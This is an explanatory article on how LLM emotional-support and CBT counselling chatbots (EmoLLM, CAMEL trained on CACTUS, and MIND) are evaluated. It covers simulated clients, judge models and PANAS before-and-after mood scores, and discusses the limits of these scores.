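# Evaluating LLM Emotional-Support Counselling Systems with Simulated Clients and Affect Questionnaires

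## How a simulated counselling session is scored

An emotional-support chatbot talks with people about what troubles them and tries to leave them less distressed. Developers can test whether it works by asking distressed people how they feel before and after a conversation, but many now use a language model in place of the people. They instruct the model to play a person seeking support (the simulated client), have it talk with the chatbot being tested (the counselling system), and use a questionnaire to score the client's mood before and after. They count an improved score in the system's favour.

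Research on such chatbots has grown quickly. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo et al., 2026) reviews 146 technical studies, 9 from 2020 and 62 from 2023. Over those years, researchers moved from models built for one narrow task, such as producing an empathetic reply, to general-purpose language models that can hold a whole conversation.

Emotional support is looser than treatment. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) define it as reducing a person's distress and helping them understand and work through their problem, and they model it on talk between peers, friends or family. Their three stages are exploration, comforting and action. They adapted these from Clara Hill's theory of helping skills, which has insight as its middle stage. There, the helper reinterprets the person's behaviour and feelings. Liu and colleagues judged insight too difficult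 and risky for inexperienced supporters, so they replaced it with comforting. They also left out the skill of challenging someone's irrational beliefs.

Treatment is aimed at a disorder, and a qualified clinician is responsible for it. The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) covers general chatbots and wellness apps that make no medical claims, and distinguishes both from regulated digital therapeutics. Its examples of emotional support are modest: another perspective on a problem, relationship advice, and suggestions for improving one's mood. The association advises people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy, but accepts that they may be a useful addition to professional care.

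The border is blurred in the research. Many counselling systems practise cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and revise unhelpful thoughts and behaviour, so they do much of the challenging that Liu and colleagues left out. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), a comparison of real and synthetic counselling conversations, notes that peer supporters often make small talk and talk about themselves, which professional norms discourage. All the collections in that comparison except the peer-support one follow those norms.

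### One evaluation from start to finish

In *CACTUS*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe a version of the procedure, and several later papers use similar ones. It begins with a client profile, the text that defines the simulated client. Their profile contains an intake form like one a new client might fill in, with a name, an age, a reason for seeking help and some history. A language model wrote each form by expanding a short persona and one negative thought (for example, someone falls off a skateboard and concludes that they are a terrible athlete). The profile also gives the client a positive, neutral or negative attitude. A positive client cooperates and volunteers detail, a negative one may be sarcastic, defend its current behaviour or change the subject, and a neutral one mixes the two. The test set has 150 profiles, each used with all three attitudes, which makes 450 cases.

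Before the conversation starts, a judge model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o, produces the first mood score. It reads the intake form and rates how strongly such a person might feel each of twenty emotions, so the score is an inference from the form.

GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then plays the client, starting from a first line written in advance. The counselling system receives that line, along with any client information the researchers provide, and replies. The two models take turns until the client model produces a marker that ends the session. The judge model then reads the conversation and rates how strongly the client might feel each of the same twenty emotions after the session. The change score is the second score minus the first.

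A result from one client proves little, so the researchers repeat the run with every client in the set and average the change scores, here separately for each attitude. They then test the next counselling system on the same cases and compare the averages. Lee and colleagues also have the judge model grade the counsellor on items from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS). This grade measures the counsellor's skill, so a system can score well even when the client's mood has not changed.

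Two later papers, *MAGneT* (2025) and *CCD-CBT* (2026), also infer the first score from the profile and use the dialogue to help infer the second. *DMT-CBT* (2026) follows each client through several sessions. It takes a baseline from the profile at "Session 0", and a newer model, GPT-5-Chat, infers the mood again after every session. *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* (2025), which uses 100 test profiles, asks the simulated client for its own score instead of using a separate judge for this step.

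### The questionnaire and its arithmetic

All of these papers use the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, or PANAS, from Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988), *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*. It was designed for people to fill in about themselves. It lists ten positive emotion words, such as "interested", "proud" and "determined", and ten negative ones, such as "upset", "guilty" and "nervous". The respondent rates each from 1 ("very slightly or not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The instructions specify the period to rate, from "right now" to how one feels in general. A test of a single session needs one of the short periods. Watson and colleagues found that scores for these periods change with a person's circumstances, such as stress and social contact.

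The questionnaire yields two largely independent scores, one for positive affect and one for negative affect. Watson and colleagues started from 60 mood words and used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together, to pick words that belonged clearly to one dimension and hardly at all to the other. Positive affect ranges from sadness and lethargy at the low end to energy, concentration and pleasurable engagement at the high end. Negative affect ranges from calm to distress of many kinds. In their samples the correlation between the two scores ran from −0.12 to −0.23, so they shared only about 1 to 5 per cent of their variance. A conversation that leaves someone calm but still listless should therefore lower the negative score and leave the positive one roughly unchanged. Neither "calm" nor "sad" is among the twenty words, so both states have to show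 up as low ratings on other words.

Researchers report each score as either a total or a mean per item. The scoring sheet that Brandeis University publishes adds up the ten ratings, which gives a total between 10 and 50. *MAGneT* averages them, which gives a mean between 1 and 5. Both formats carry the same information, but the total is ten times the mean, so a change of 0.8 is substantial in a mean per item and very small in a total.

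Dana, a client invented for this example, is 34. She lost her job two months ago, has hidden this from her parents and thinks of herself as a failure. A judge model rates her before and after a session with counselling system A.

| Positive word | Before | After | Negative word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested | 2 | 3 | Distressed | 5 | 3 |
| Excited | 1 | 1 | Upset | 4 | 3 |
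| Strong | 1 | 2 | Guilty | 4 | 2 |
| Enthusiastic | 1 | 2 | Scared | 3 | 2 |
| Proud | 1 | 2 | Hostile | 1 | 1 |
| Alert | 3 | 3 | Irritable | 2 | 2 |
| Inspired | 1 | 2 | Ashamed | 4 | 3 |
| Determined | 2 | 4 | Nervous | 4 | 3 |
| Attentive | 3 | 4 | Jittery | 3 | 2 |
| Active | 2 | 2 | Afraid | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **17** | **25** | **Total** | **33** | **23** |
| **Mean per item** | **1.7** | **2.5** | **Mean per item** | **3.3** | **2.3** |

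Her positive affect change score is 25 − 17 = +8, or +0.8 per item. Her negative affect change score is 23 − 33 = −10, or −1.0 per item, which is an improvement because lower negative affect is better.

Suppose Dana, with the same profile and starting scores, talks to system B and ends at 23 for positive affect and 22 for negative affect, changes of +6 and −11. System A did better on positive affect by two points, and system B did better on negative affect by one. The questionnaire has no rule for weighing one difference against the other.

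When two systems share a baseline, the difference between their change scores equals the difference between their final scores. For positive affect, (25 − 17) − (23 − 17) = 25 − 23. An error in the baseline therefore cannot bias the comparison towards either system, but it can make both look more effective than they are.

The baseline also limits how far a score can move. Dana's negative total could fall by up to 23 points, to the minimum of 10. When Watson and colleagues asked people, mostly students, how they felt "right now", their negative totals averaged 14.8, and a score at that average could fall by less than five points. The client profiles therefore partly determine how much improvement is possible.

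The average change can also be positive when some clients get worse. If Dana's positive score rises by 8, a second client's rises by 3 and a third's falls by 2, the mean change is +3, and a table with only the mean doesn't show that one client in three ended up worse.

### Where the method came from, and why the client is simulated

Psychotherapy researchers used PANAS with human patients before anyone tried it on chatbots. Saxon and colleagues, for instance, published a study of affect during CBT in 2017. In dialogue research, Liu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how intense their bad feeling was, from 1 to 5, before and after chatting with a trained human supporter. The average fell from 4.04 to 2.14. Some of that fall comes from selection, because one criterion for including a conversation in the dataset was an improvement of at least one point. *HealMe* (2024) used PANAS to evaluate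 a chatbot, still with human clients. A psychologist explained the questionnaire, the client filled it in, and the psychologist left the room before the client began talking with the model.

Simulated clients have a precedent in medical education, where schools train actors to play patients. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to play the client and also had it answer questionnaires about the session. *CACTUS*, published the same year, applied PANAS to simulated clients and reports being the first to do so.

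Wang and colleagues, who state that they do not advocate using language models for therapy, give an ethical reason for using simulated clients. An untested counselling system may produce harmful text, and it is better that no distressed person reads it. Using actors as clients does not fully solve this, because they read the same text and playing a patient for long periods can cause discomfort.

A second reason to use simulated clients is that they make it easier to compare systems. A person who has already told their story to one system is in a different state when they talk to the next, and different people bring different problems. A simulated client can talk to every system with the same history and no memory of the others. *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* leaves PANAS out of its comparison of datasets on the grounds that the scores can't be compared unless the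 clients are the same.

Simulated sessions also cost less than sessions with actors. A research group can run 450 simulated sessions, change the system and run them all again, whereas hiring and training actors for 450 sessions would be a large undertaking.

These are good reasons, but the words "same" and "repeatable" need some qualification. The profile stays the same, but the client's replies depend on what the counselling system writes and on chance. In *CACTUS*, the client and counsellor models generate text with some randomness, so a second run of the same case produces a different conversation. Other researchers can still reproduce the set-up, and the average over many cases should be fairly stable.

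### Three questions behind one number

A reader can use a change score to judge whether the simulated client's score moved, whether this system moved it more than another did, or whether a person would feel better. These are different questions, as a small published example shows. In *Steering the Compass*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play 20 clients and tested two counselling systems: GPT-4o itself and a smaller model they had trained to choose a CBT strategy before each reply. They report means per item.

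| | Positive affect | Negative affect |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 2.04 | 3.49 |
| After GPT-4o | 2.97 | 2.10 |
| After the strategy-trained model | 3.10 | 1.97 |

With GPT-4o as counsellor, positive affect rose by 0.93 and negative affect fell by 1.39, which are large changes on a scale of 1 to 5. The counselling may have caused them, but the scoring model might also give better mood scores after almost any polite conversation that ends in thanks. Separating these explanations requires a control condition, in which the client has no session or has a conversation without the component being tested, and the table doesn't include one.

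The strategy-trained model did better than GPT-4o by 0.13 on each score, or 1.3 points on the 10-to-50 totals. This difference is small compared with the change seen with both systems, it is based on 20 clients, and the table doesn't show how much the clients varied. GPT-4o is an active comparator, meaning that it also provides counselling and may itself change the scores. A narrow gap could mean that both systems helped the simulated clients, or that the scores would have improved whichever system was used.

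Wang and colleagues conclude that their result points to the potential of strategy-guided CBT "in real-world therapeutic settings", but no people took part in their experiment. Applying the result to people requires separate evidence, because a sensible expectation about mood can fail when real participants fill in the form. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a study of language models in nutrition, tracked its participants' PANAS scores from week to week. The researchers expected the clearest improvement in the group that could use an empathetic nutrition counsellor. That group's positive affect did not change and its negative affect got very slightly worse, while a group that had only a text-rephrasing feature improved most. The parallel is loose, because nutrition advice is not emotional support. A poor simulated score doesn't prove that a system would fail with people either, because a system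 that makes no progress with a simulated client instructed to resist might still help a person who came wanting to talk.

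## The systems compared: EmoLLM, CACTUS and MIND

EmoLLM, CACTUS and MIND are different kinds of things, although a results table can list them as if they were three similar chatbots. EmoLLM is a family of chatbots, so a reader needs to know which member the researchers tested. CACTUS is a collection of written dialogues for training a chatbot. MIND is a set of prompts that turn a general-purpose language model into interactive fiction. Each name also closely resembles another one in the same literature.

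### EmoLLM

The EmoLLM that counselling evaluations use is a Chinese open-source project. A group called SmartFlowAI hosts the code, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository to January 2024. The developers fine-tuned many existing language models, including InternLM2, Qwen, ChatGLM, Baichuan and Llama 3, by training them further on new examples, mostly conversations about mental health.

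Other language models wrote part of EmoLLM's training data. According to the project's data tutorial, the developers paired each emotion on a list with each area of life on another, which gave 16 × 28 = 448 scenarios. They then had four Chinese commercial models write about 10,000 conversations, some with a single exchange and some longer. They also added a small set of examples in which the chatbot explains who it is.

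EmoLLM's later data collection is much larger, with roughly 1.74 million items. It has nine general sets and five role-play sets, which are written in the voices of characters such as a mother or a scientist. About 1.5 million of the items come from SoulChat, an earlier Chinese project on empathetic dialogue. The project's dataset list doesn't show which sets were used to train which model.

The *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025), on a lightweight Chinese counselling model that borrows from EmoLLM's design, lists three methods the EmoLLM team used for fine-tuning. Full-parameter training adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices beside them. QLoRA does the same but compresses the original weights to save memory. SmartFlowAI's instructions for the QLoRA version of InternLM2-7B-chat call for an A100 graphics card with 40 GB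 of memory, so a small group could do the work. The full EmoLLM application can also retrieve passages from a document store before it replies, so an evaluator who downloads only the model tests it without retrieval.

For their general evaluation, EmoLLM's developers split long conversations into single exchanges, had each model write the reply, and used ROUGE and BLEU to measure how many words and word sequences it shared with a reference reply. The base version of InternLM2-7B did best after ten passes of QLoRA training, scoring 43.5 per cent on ROUGE-1 (single words) and 16.7 per cent on BLEU-4 (sequences of up to four words). The chat version with full-parameter training scored 32.5 and 5.0 per cent. The models' scores differ a good deal, but they have little to do with mood, since a reply can comfort someone without using the reference's words.

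In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked eight counsellors to play difficult clients with Chinese support systems, including EmoLLM, and rate the conversations. EmoLLM was one of the two highest-rated specialised systems, but the general-purpose model Doubao was rated higher. Only three counsellors rated each system, and Yang, Li and colleagues treat the ratings as descriptive.

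Slipstream-Max's *Emollm InternLM2.5 7B chat GGUF fp16*, a repackaged copy of one of the EmoLLM models, carries a disclaimer that EmoLLM offers emotional support and related advice but cannot yet provide professional counselling or psychotherapy.

Two other projects have nearly the same name. Ecosyste.ms' *EmoLLMs* entry, with a final "s", describes models and annotation tools that classify the emotion in a text or score its strength, but don't provide counselling. The developers of *EmoLLM* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reason, before replying, about how a person appraises a situation. This system covers emotional support as well as technical help, medical consultation and academic peer review, so "EmoLLM" in a table from after March 2026 could plausibly refer to it.

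A paper's citation usually shows which EmoLLM it used. Yang and colleagues cite "Team, 2024", which matches "EmoLLM Team", the author name in the Chinese project's own citation entry. *EmoStage* (2025), a paper on generating empathetic counselling replies, links to SmartFlowAI's repository and specifies the fine-tuned version of Qwen-7B. The tutorial's default was InternLM2-7B, so two papers can report scores for the same EmoLLM project but have tested different models.

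### CACTUS, and the model called CAMEL

Lee and colleagues built CACTUS because real counselling transcripts are private and because language models made mistakes when they wrote counselling dialogues unaided. In one test, the researchers gave psychological experts and GPT-4o the same 150 negative thoughts and asked which CBT technique suited each. In almost half the cases, GPT-4o chose evidence-based questioning, in which the counsellor asks what supports the thought, while the experts spread their choices more evenly. The models also tended to give the client a conclusion ("Remind yourself of positive moments") instead of helping the client reach one.

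Each CACTUS dialogue begins with the same kind of profile as the test cases, an intake form plus an attitude. The source material comes from PatternReframe, a crowdsourced collection of personas and negative thoughts that gives the unhelpful pattern behind each thought and a healthier version of the thought.

Next, the model acting as counsellor receives the negative thought, its pattern and the healthier version, and selects the three CBT techniques most likely to lead from the negative thought to the healthier one. For a client who thinks "I'm such a useless social person" because others see them as a nerd, a suitable technique is "alternative perspective", which means looking for another way to see the same facts. The model then writes a session plan around the chosen techniques, to keep the counsellor from simply announcing the healthier thought.

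GPT-4o then writes the whole conversation as a script, including both roles. Lee and colleagues also tried having separate models take turns in the two roles, but found the scripts more natural. However, GPT-4o is given the client's problem, the plan and the desired ending before it writes both parts. The scripted counsellor therefore never has to respond to a client whose next line is outside its control, as a chatbot trained on these scripts must do in a simulated session.

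In the last step, the researchers removed badly formatted and very short dialogues, scored the rest from 0 to 6 on six CTRS items, and discarded any dialogue with an average below 5. They kept 86.3 per cent, or 31,577 dialogues, with about 16.6 turns each. Crowdworkers compared samples of 100 dialogues with samples from two other counselling datasets, Psych8k and SmileChat. They preferred CACTUS on helpfulness, empathy, guidance and coherence, though its lead over SmileChat in coherence was not statistically significant.

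CAMEL is the chatbot that Lee and colleagues trained on this dataset, in one version from Meta's Llama 2 and another from Llama 3. It works in two stages, first writing a plan and then its replies. For comparison they also fine-tuned Llama 3 on Psych8k and on SmileChat, and they prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo to make a CBT plan without any fine-tuning. A judge model gave these CTRS scores, out of 6, for conversations with simulated clients:

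| CTRS item | CAMEL (Llama 3) | Psych8k (Llama 3) | SmileChat (Llama 3) | GPT-3.5-Turbo with CBT plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 4.42 | 3.96 | 3.97 | 4.03 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 5.97 | 4.97 | 4.54 | 5.63 |
| Collaboration | 4.81 | 3.69 | 3.54 | 4.10 |
| Guided discovery | 4.40 | 2.90 | 2.35 | 3.44 |
| Focus | 4.11 | 3.90 | 3.89 | 4.17 |
| Strategy | 5.11 | 4.03 | 3.75 | 4.62 |

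The three Llama 3 columns allow a fairly clean comparison because they share a base model. CAMEL's largest lead is in guided discovery, the skill of using questions to lead clients to their own conclusions, which the planning step was meant to teach. CAMEL barely differs from the others on focus, which concerns the thoughts and behaviours most in need of change, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with a plan scores slightly higher there.

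Lee and colleagues also tested planning on its own, with GPT-3.5-Turbo. A plan without CBT techniques made almost no difference to any score. A plan with them raised the strategy score from 4.07 to 4.62 and changed the other five by less than 0.2, so CAMEL's lead probably comes from its training data as well as from planning.

These results are somewhat circular. The researchers selected CAMEL's training dialogues for high CTRS scores and then graded CAMEL on the same kind of six-item scale, which gave it an advantage over models whose training data hadn't been filtered this way. Even so, its six scores average 4.80, a little below the 5 that a dialogue needed to enter the dataset. Lee and colleagues report that an evaluation by psychological experts also supported CACTUS, which is some reassurance that the judge model's scores didn't just reflect a familiar style.

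A row labelled "CACTUS" in a table of counselling systems most likely means CAMEL. *CCD-CBT* and *DiaCBT* (2025) both test CAMEL under that name. But a researcher could fine-tune a newer model on the CACTUS dialogues and name it after the dataset, and its scores would be weak evidence of how CAMEL performs. In other papers, "CACTUS" means the dialogues. *Feel the Difference?* (2025), for example, compares how emotions change in these dialogues and in real CBT sessions, and does not test a chatbot.

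"CAMEL" is also ambiguous. An unrelated 2023 framework with the same name has language models divide up a task by playing different roles. Its full title includes the phrase "mind exploration", so it can also turn up in searches for MIND.

### MIND

*MIND* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is based on a virtual-reality exercise for people who are harsh on themselves. The participant comforts a crying child, then switches places and hears their own words from the child's position. *MIND* turns this into a text game in which the user, called the player, comforts a character who has the player's own worries and unhelpful thoughts. The name stands for Multi-agent INner Dialogue, and the agents are four roles, each with its own prompt.

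The player starts by stating a concern, W, and choosing a theme, T, such as work or family. Each round i then runs as follows:

1. The trigger writes a scene, Sᵢ, from W and T. After the first round it also uses the player's last words of comfort, Cᵢ₋₁, and the strategist's last plan, Pᵢ₋₁.
2. The devil reads the scene and writes distorted thoughts, Dᵢ, in the first person, as the player's "alternate self". It too uses Cᵢ₋₁ and Pᵢ₋₁ after the first round.
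3. The guide reads Sᵢ and Dᵢ and produces advice for the player, Gᵢ, together with a running summary of the story, Mᵢ.
4. The player reads all this and writes comforting words, Cᵢ.
5. The strategist takes the summary and Cᵢ, decides whether the character's thinking has shifted, and plans the next part of the story, Pᵢ.

The game ends when the strategist judges that the distorted thinking has gone, or when the player stops.

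In the published example, the player works hard, gets poor marks and has come to believe that effort is useless. The trigger describes a girl staring at a failed exercise in a nearly empty study room at two in the morning. The devil has her conclude that she isn't made for studying and will fail again. The guide suggests sympathising first, then looking for evidence against that conclusion, such as past successes. The player tells the girl that she may just have used the wrong method. The strategist decides that she still feels stupid but has begun to question her method, and the next scene starts from there. By the end of the fourth round she is working on a problem again, but the strategist has not yet marked the story as finished.

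Chen and colleagues wrote the prompts so that the character doesn't recover too easily. They tell the devil that it always has some distorted thoughts and is more likely to argue than agree. They tell the strategist that change comes slowly, and only when the comfort fits well. But they also give the strategist the goal of correcting the character's thinking by the end of the story, so the plot moves towards recovery regardless of how the player feels.

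This makes MIND awkward to test with a standard simulated client, which describes a problem and waits for help. MIND needs a client that offers comfort. When Chen and colleagues run the system automatically, they use a language model as the player. Their prompt describes it as a patient with distorted thoughts whose task is to comfort someone similar, partly by following the guide's advice. To compare MIND with EmoLLM, an evaluator would have to rewrite the client's instructions along these lines, give the client a theme, and let the strategist end the session.

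Scoring a MIND transcript also needs care because it contains two distressed people, the client and the devil's character, and the character's feelings take up much more of the text. If a judge model confuses the two, it will credit the client with the character's recovery, which the strategist wrote. Asking the simulated client to rate itself would reduce this risk, but its rating could be influenced by the story it has just read, in which someone with the same problem gets better. An evaluator could avoid the difficulty by using only the guide and letting it talk to the client directly, but that would test an ordinary chatbot rather than MIND.

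Chen and colleagues evaluated MIND with practitioners' ratings rather than a before-and-after questionnaire. They recruited seven practitioners (one psychiatrist, two psychotherapists, two rehabilitation therapists and two nurses) to compare MIND with a chatbot, traditional counselling and a text version of the virtual-reality exercise. The practitioners scored each from 1 to 5 on immersion, coherence, engagement, emotional relief, satisfaction and interest. MIND scored 5 for interest and satisfaction, and its engagement score was 17.1 per cent above that of traditional counselling, the next best. The paper is inconsistent on emotional relief, where MIND was ahead according to a chart caption but either ahead or level according to the main text.

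Chen and colleagues define "emotional relief" as whether the interaction reduces the user's stress or anxiety. This sounds close to what PANAS measures, but they took no rating beforehand, so it isn't a change score. They also sensibly excluded anyone with a current mental illness or at risk of self-harm. The ratings are therefore professional opinions on whether MIND would relieve someone, given by people who had not come for help.

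The perfect scores also look unreliable. When evaluators rated five further examples on each of seven themes, average satisfaction ranged from 3.71 to 4.49, and emotional relief was lowest for family issues, at 3.71. In another test, seven clinical psychology researchers gave lower ratings when Chen and colleagues removed the guide, the strategist or the running summary. This suggests that each part helps, but the researchers judged only three examples of each version.

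MindChat, a Chinese chatbot that other developers released in 2023, is separate from MIND. Chen and colleagues mention it as earlier work and say it was trained on one million multi-turn mental-health conversations. Unlike MIND, it is an ordinary counselling chatbot and fits the standard procedure without changes. Yang and colleagues tested MindChat alongside EmoLLM and did not test MIND, so an entry with "Mind" in its name in a table of Chinese support models is more likely to be MindChat.

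### What differs besides the counselling

| | EmoLLM | CAMEL (from CACTUS) | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Family of fine-tuned models | Fine-tuned model that plans, then replies | Prompts for four roles |
| Underlying model | Varies; InternLM2-7B and Qwen-7B are common | Llama 2 or Llama 3 | Gemini-2.0-flash in its main experiments |
| Language | Chinese | English | Chinese |
| Client's part | Describes a problem and receives support | Describes a problem and works through it with CBT | Comforts a character with the same problem |
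| Developers' own test | Word overlap with reference replies | CTRS and PANAS scores from a judge model | Practitioners' ratings |

An evaluator comparing these systems directly has to choose a language. English clients suit CAMEL, and Chinese clients suit EmoLLM and MIND. Chen and colleagues evaluated MIND only in Chinese and list this as a limitation. A translated prompt may work well with a strong multilingual model, but it is less likely to work with a 7-billion-parameter model heavily fine-tuned on Chinese conversations.

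The age of the underlying model may matter even more. CAMEL's published weights date from 2024, and EmoLLM's common versions build on models of about the same age. MIND has no weights, so researchers can run its prompts on the newest model. When Yang and colleagues scored 17 systems with cooperative simulated clients, the large general-purpose models generally beat the specialised ones, and they suggest that skill at emotional support comes partly from general language ability. If MIND on a 2026 model outscores CAMEL on Llama 3, the two years between the models could account for the whole difference. Running the same new model with a plain counselling prompt would help to separate the effect of MIND's prompts from that of the model. Chen and colleagues' chatbot comparison is similar, since it also uses a language model as a psychologist.

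Session length is hard to equalise. In *DiaCBT*, conversations with CAMEL lasted 9.4 turns on average and contained between seven and eight questions from the counsellor. One round of MIND includes a scene, a page of someone's thoughts and a set of suggestions, and the client writes a long reply. If every system has the same turn limit, MIND's client therefore reads and writes far more than CAMEL's. A shared word limit could instead end MIND's story after a round or two, before the devil has stopped arguing.

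## How language models play the client

The designers of a simulated client decide what problem it has, how willing it is to talk, what it holds back and when it leaves. The change score depends on these decisions as well as on the counselling, so two research groups that design their clients differently can get different results for the same system.

### Building a client

Designers begin with a case. The cases in *CACTUS* are largely invented, but later projects use fuller material. *CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) started from more than 1,500 published Chinese counselling cases. GPT-4o extracted details such as family background, life events and current concerns, and two psychologists checked them against the originals. The researchers then chose 500 profiles that covered a wide range of problems and personalities, including 43 children under 12. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and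 colleagues, 2026) collected real examples through questionnaires and used language models to expand them into 100 profiles. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (Heo, Jin and Jo, 2026) used 11,066 conversations from large Reddit forums such as r/mentalhealth. A one- or two-sentence summary of each opening post became the client's main problem.

The model plays the client from a profile. Some profiles, like the intake form in CACTUS, mostly list facts. Patient-Ψ, a 2024 simulator for training counsellors, uses a cognitive conceptualisation diagram, a CBT chart that connects a person's core beliefs with their assumptions and coping habits. For Dana, the invented client who lost her job, the core belief might be "I'm a failure", the assumption "if my parents find out, they'll stop respecting me", and the coping habit secrecy. This gives Dana a reason to avoid talking about her parents,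 which the model can act on. An intake form might record only that she hasn't told them she lost her job.

In *PATIENTACT*, Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) object that the diagram doesn't explain where the beliefs came from or what keeps them going. Their simulator, PatientAct, adds a clinical summary called the 5Ps: the presenting problem, what precipitated it, what predisposed the person to it, what perpetuates it and what protects against it. Dana's secrecy could perpetuate her problem, because she has to avoid her parents' calls and so loses their support.

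CACTUS gives each client one of three attitudes, which the client keeps for the whole session. Lee and colleagues adapted the behaviours for these attitudes from an earlier study of how clients react in online counselling. Patient-Ψ also gives each client a fixed conversational style. Sabour and colleagues point out that a client with a fixed "resistant" style resists an empathetic counsellor as much as a dismissive one, so a counselling system can't earn its cooperation.

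Heo and colleagues replace the single attitude with nine features, including resistance, engagement, self-disclosure, coping strategy, message length and swearing. One of their profiles describes a client rejected by medical schools who is highly engaged but highly resistant, reveals little, swears, and reacts negatively to every reply. An attitude label such as "negative" would not distinguish this client from one who answers "idk" and leaves.

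### Deciding what the client reveals

In the simplest design, the whole profile goes into the prompt, and the client can mention any of it in its first message. The CARE-Bench prompt limits the client to 50 words at a time and tells it not to keep thanking the counsellor, ask for help unprompted or be too aware of its own emotions and needs.

Wang and colleagues also had ten psychologists talk with the CARE-Bench clients and comment on what seemed realistic or false. The researchers turned these comments into principles for each profile, five on average and as many as 22. One client, for instance, should stubbornly reject suggestions at first and show helplessness only later. The researchers considered a client's principles complete only after two psychologists had approved the client. Each time a client drafts a reply, a language model rewrites the principles as yes-or-no questions, checks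 the draft against those that apply and revises the draft if it fails.

PatientAct uses the client's level of trust in the counsellor to control when the client reveals information. Basic facts and the current concern are always available to the client model. The rest of the profile is split into items, each with a minimum trust level and tags for the topics that would bring it up. Trust runs from 1 to 4 and starts at 2.5. After each exchange, the program estimates how the counsellor's words would affect this particular client and can raise or lower trust by 0.25 or 0.5.

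Suppose Dana's poor sleep has a threshold of 1.5, her secret a threshold of 3.0, and a painful childhood memory a threshold of 4.0. Her trust is at 2.5, so she can discuss her sleep immediately. If the counsellor asks about her parents straight away, the secret stays locked and she changes the subject. Two slightly helpful replies raise her trust to 3.0 and unlock the secret, but one clumsy reply can lock it again. The memory needs at least three very helpful replies, since 2.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.0. Before Dana answers, PatientAct also selects her emotional reaction and behaviour. If the behaviour is resistance, it selects a form, such as saying very little, switching topic or becoming defensive.

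EmoHarbor models the client's private thoughts. After each reply from the counselling system, a component called the Thinker writes down how the client interprets the situation, what they feel and what they now want from the conversation. A second component, the Talker, uses these notes to write the client's next message. The counselling system receives only the message, while the client's memory stores both the message and the notes. "Don't be too hard on yourself" can therefore reassure one client but annoy a perfectionist who thinks the remark makes light of their standards. A third component later uses the notes to rate the support.

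Heo and colleagues trained their client. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict the help-seeker's next message in the Reddit conversations, given the profile and everything written so far. They then froze the model's weights and attached four small sets of new ones, called experts, to every linear layer. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

y = Wx + α₁Δ₁(x) + α₂Δ₂(x) + α₃Δ₃(x) + α₄Δ₄(x)

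Here W is the frozen layer, each Δ is one expert's adjustment, and the four α values add up to 1. A small network calculates the α values from the profile's features once per conversation, so the profile keeps its influence even in long conversations. During training, the researchers also rewarded this network for giving different mixtures to clients with different features. One expert came to specialise in open, cooperative clients and another in withdrawn ones, although the researchers hadn't assigned the experts any roles.

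A simulated session needs a stopping rule. In CACTUS, the client model determines when the session ends. CARE-Bench tells its client to talk for at least 15 rounds before saying "Goodbye". EmoHarbor allows at most 15 turns, and its client can leave earlier by writing something like "I don't want to continue". The Reddit-trained client learned to produce an end marker, and its profile specifies whether the conversation should be short, medium or long.

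The rule for ending the conversation can affect the mood score. If a simulated client leaves as soon as it is satisfied, the judge model rates its mood at a favourable moment. A client that has to stay for 15 rounds can't leave a bad counsellor early, though a person using a chatbot easily could.

### Clients that recover too readily

The most common complaint about simulated clients is that they cooperate too much. Lee and colleagues noticed this while designing CACTUS. Their early clients were consistently positive ("I am willing to try it") and described their own problems in a therapist's vocabulary ("It might be labeling"). They used the intake forms and the three attitudes to try to correct this. This seems to have worked in part, since clients with a positive attitude generally improved more than those with a negative one. But even the negative clients improved on average on both PANAS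 scores with all three counselling systems compared.

Sabour and colleagues gave one clinical situation to four simulators and had each talk with the same counselling model. The Patient-Ψ client revealed the central problem in its relationship by the fourth turn and was suggesting its own solutions by the middle of the session. The client from AnnaAgent, which adjusts the client's emotions as the conversation proceeds, never pushed back. The client from ConsistentMI, which tracks readiness to change, was supposed to be someone not yet considering change, but it agreed with everything the counsellor reflected back, ran out of things to say and ended in repeated thank-yous and goodbyes. These excerpts come from a single case, but they fit the complaints in other papers.

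There are several likely reasons why simulated clients may not talk like real ones. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the underlying models, which tend to be wordy and cooperative whatever role they play. Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) add in *PSI-Bench* that safety training makes it harder for a model to imitate how depressed people talk. The prompt contributes too, because a model is likely to mention the client's deepest fear if the prompt states it.

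A more capable model doesn't necessarily play a difficult client better when asked to. To test whether clients followed their profiles, Heo and colleagues labelled the finished conversations with the same nine features and compared the labels with the instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.32, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.43 and the Reddit-trained client scored 0.55. GPT-5's clients all received the same engagement label, whatever level their profiles specified. Even the Reddit-trained client scored only 0.43 on resistance. The labels are uncertain, since human annotators agreed with one another only 57 per cent of the time on the psychological features.

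The clients also sound surprisingly cheerful. Heo and colleagues measured their tone with VADER, which scores the sentiment of a text from −1 to 1. Clients from four earlier simulators were meant to be in distress, but they averaged between 0.61 and 0.96. The Reddit-trained clients averaged −0.06.

A cooperative client raises the change score of every system it talks to. Suppose a client gains 7 points of positive affect from any polite conversation, and one counselling system adds 1 point while another adds 2. The systems' change scores are +8 and +9, so both look effective, although most of the improvement came from the client.

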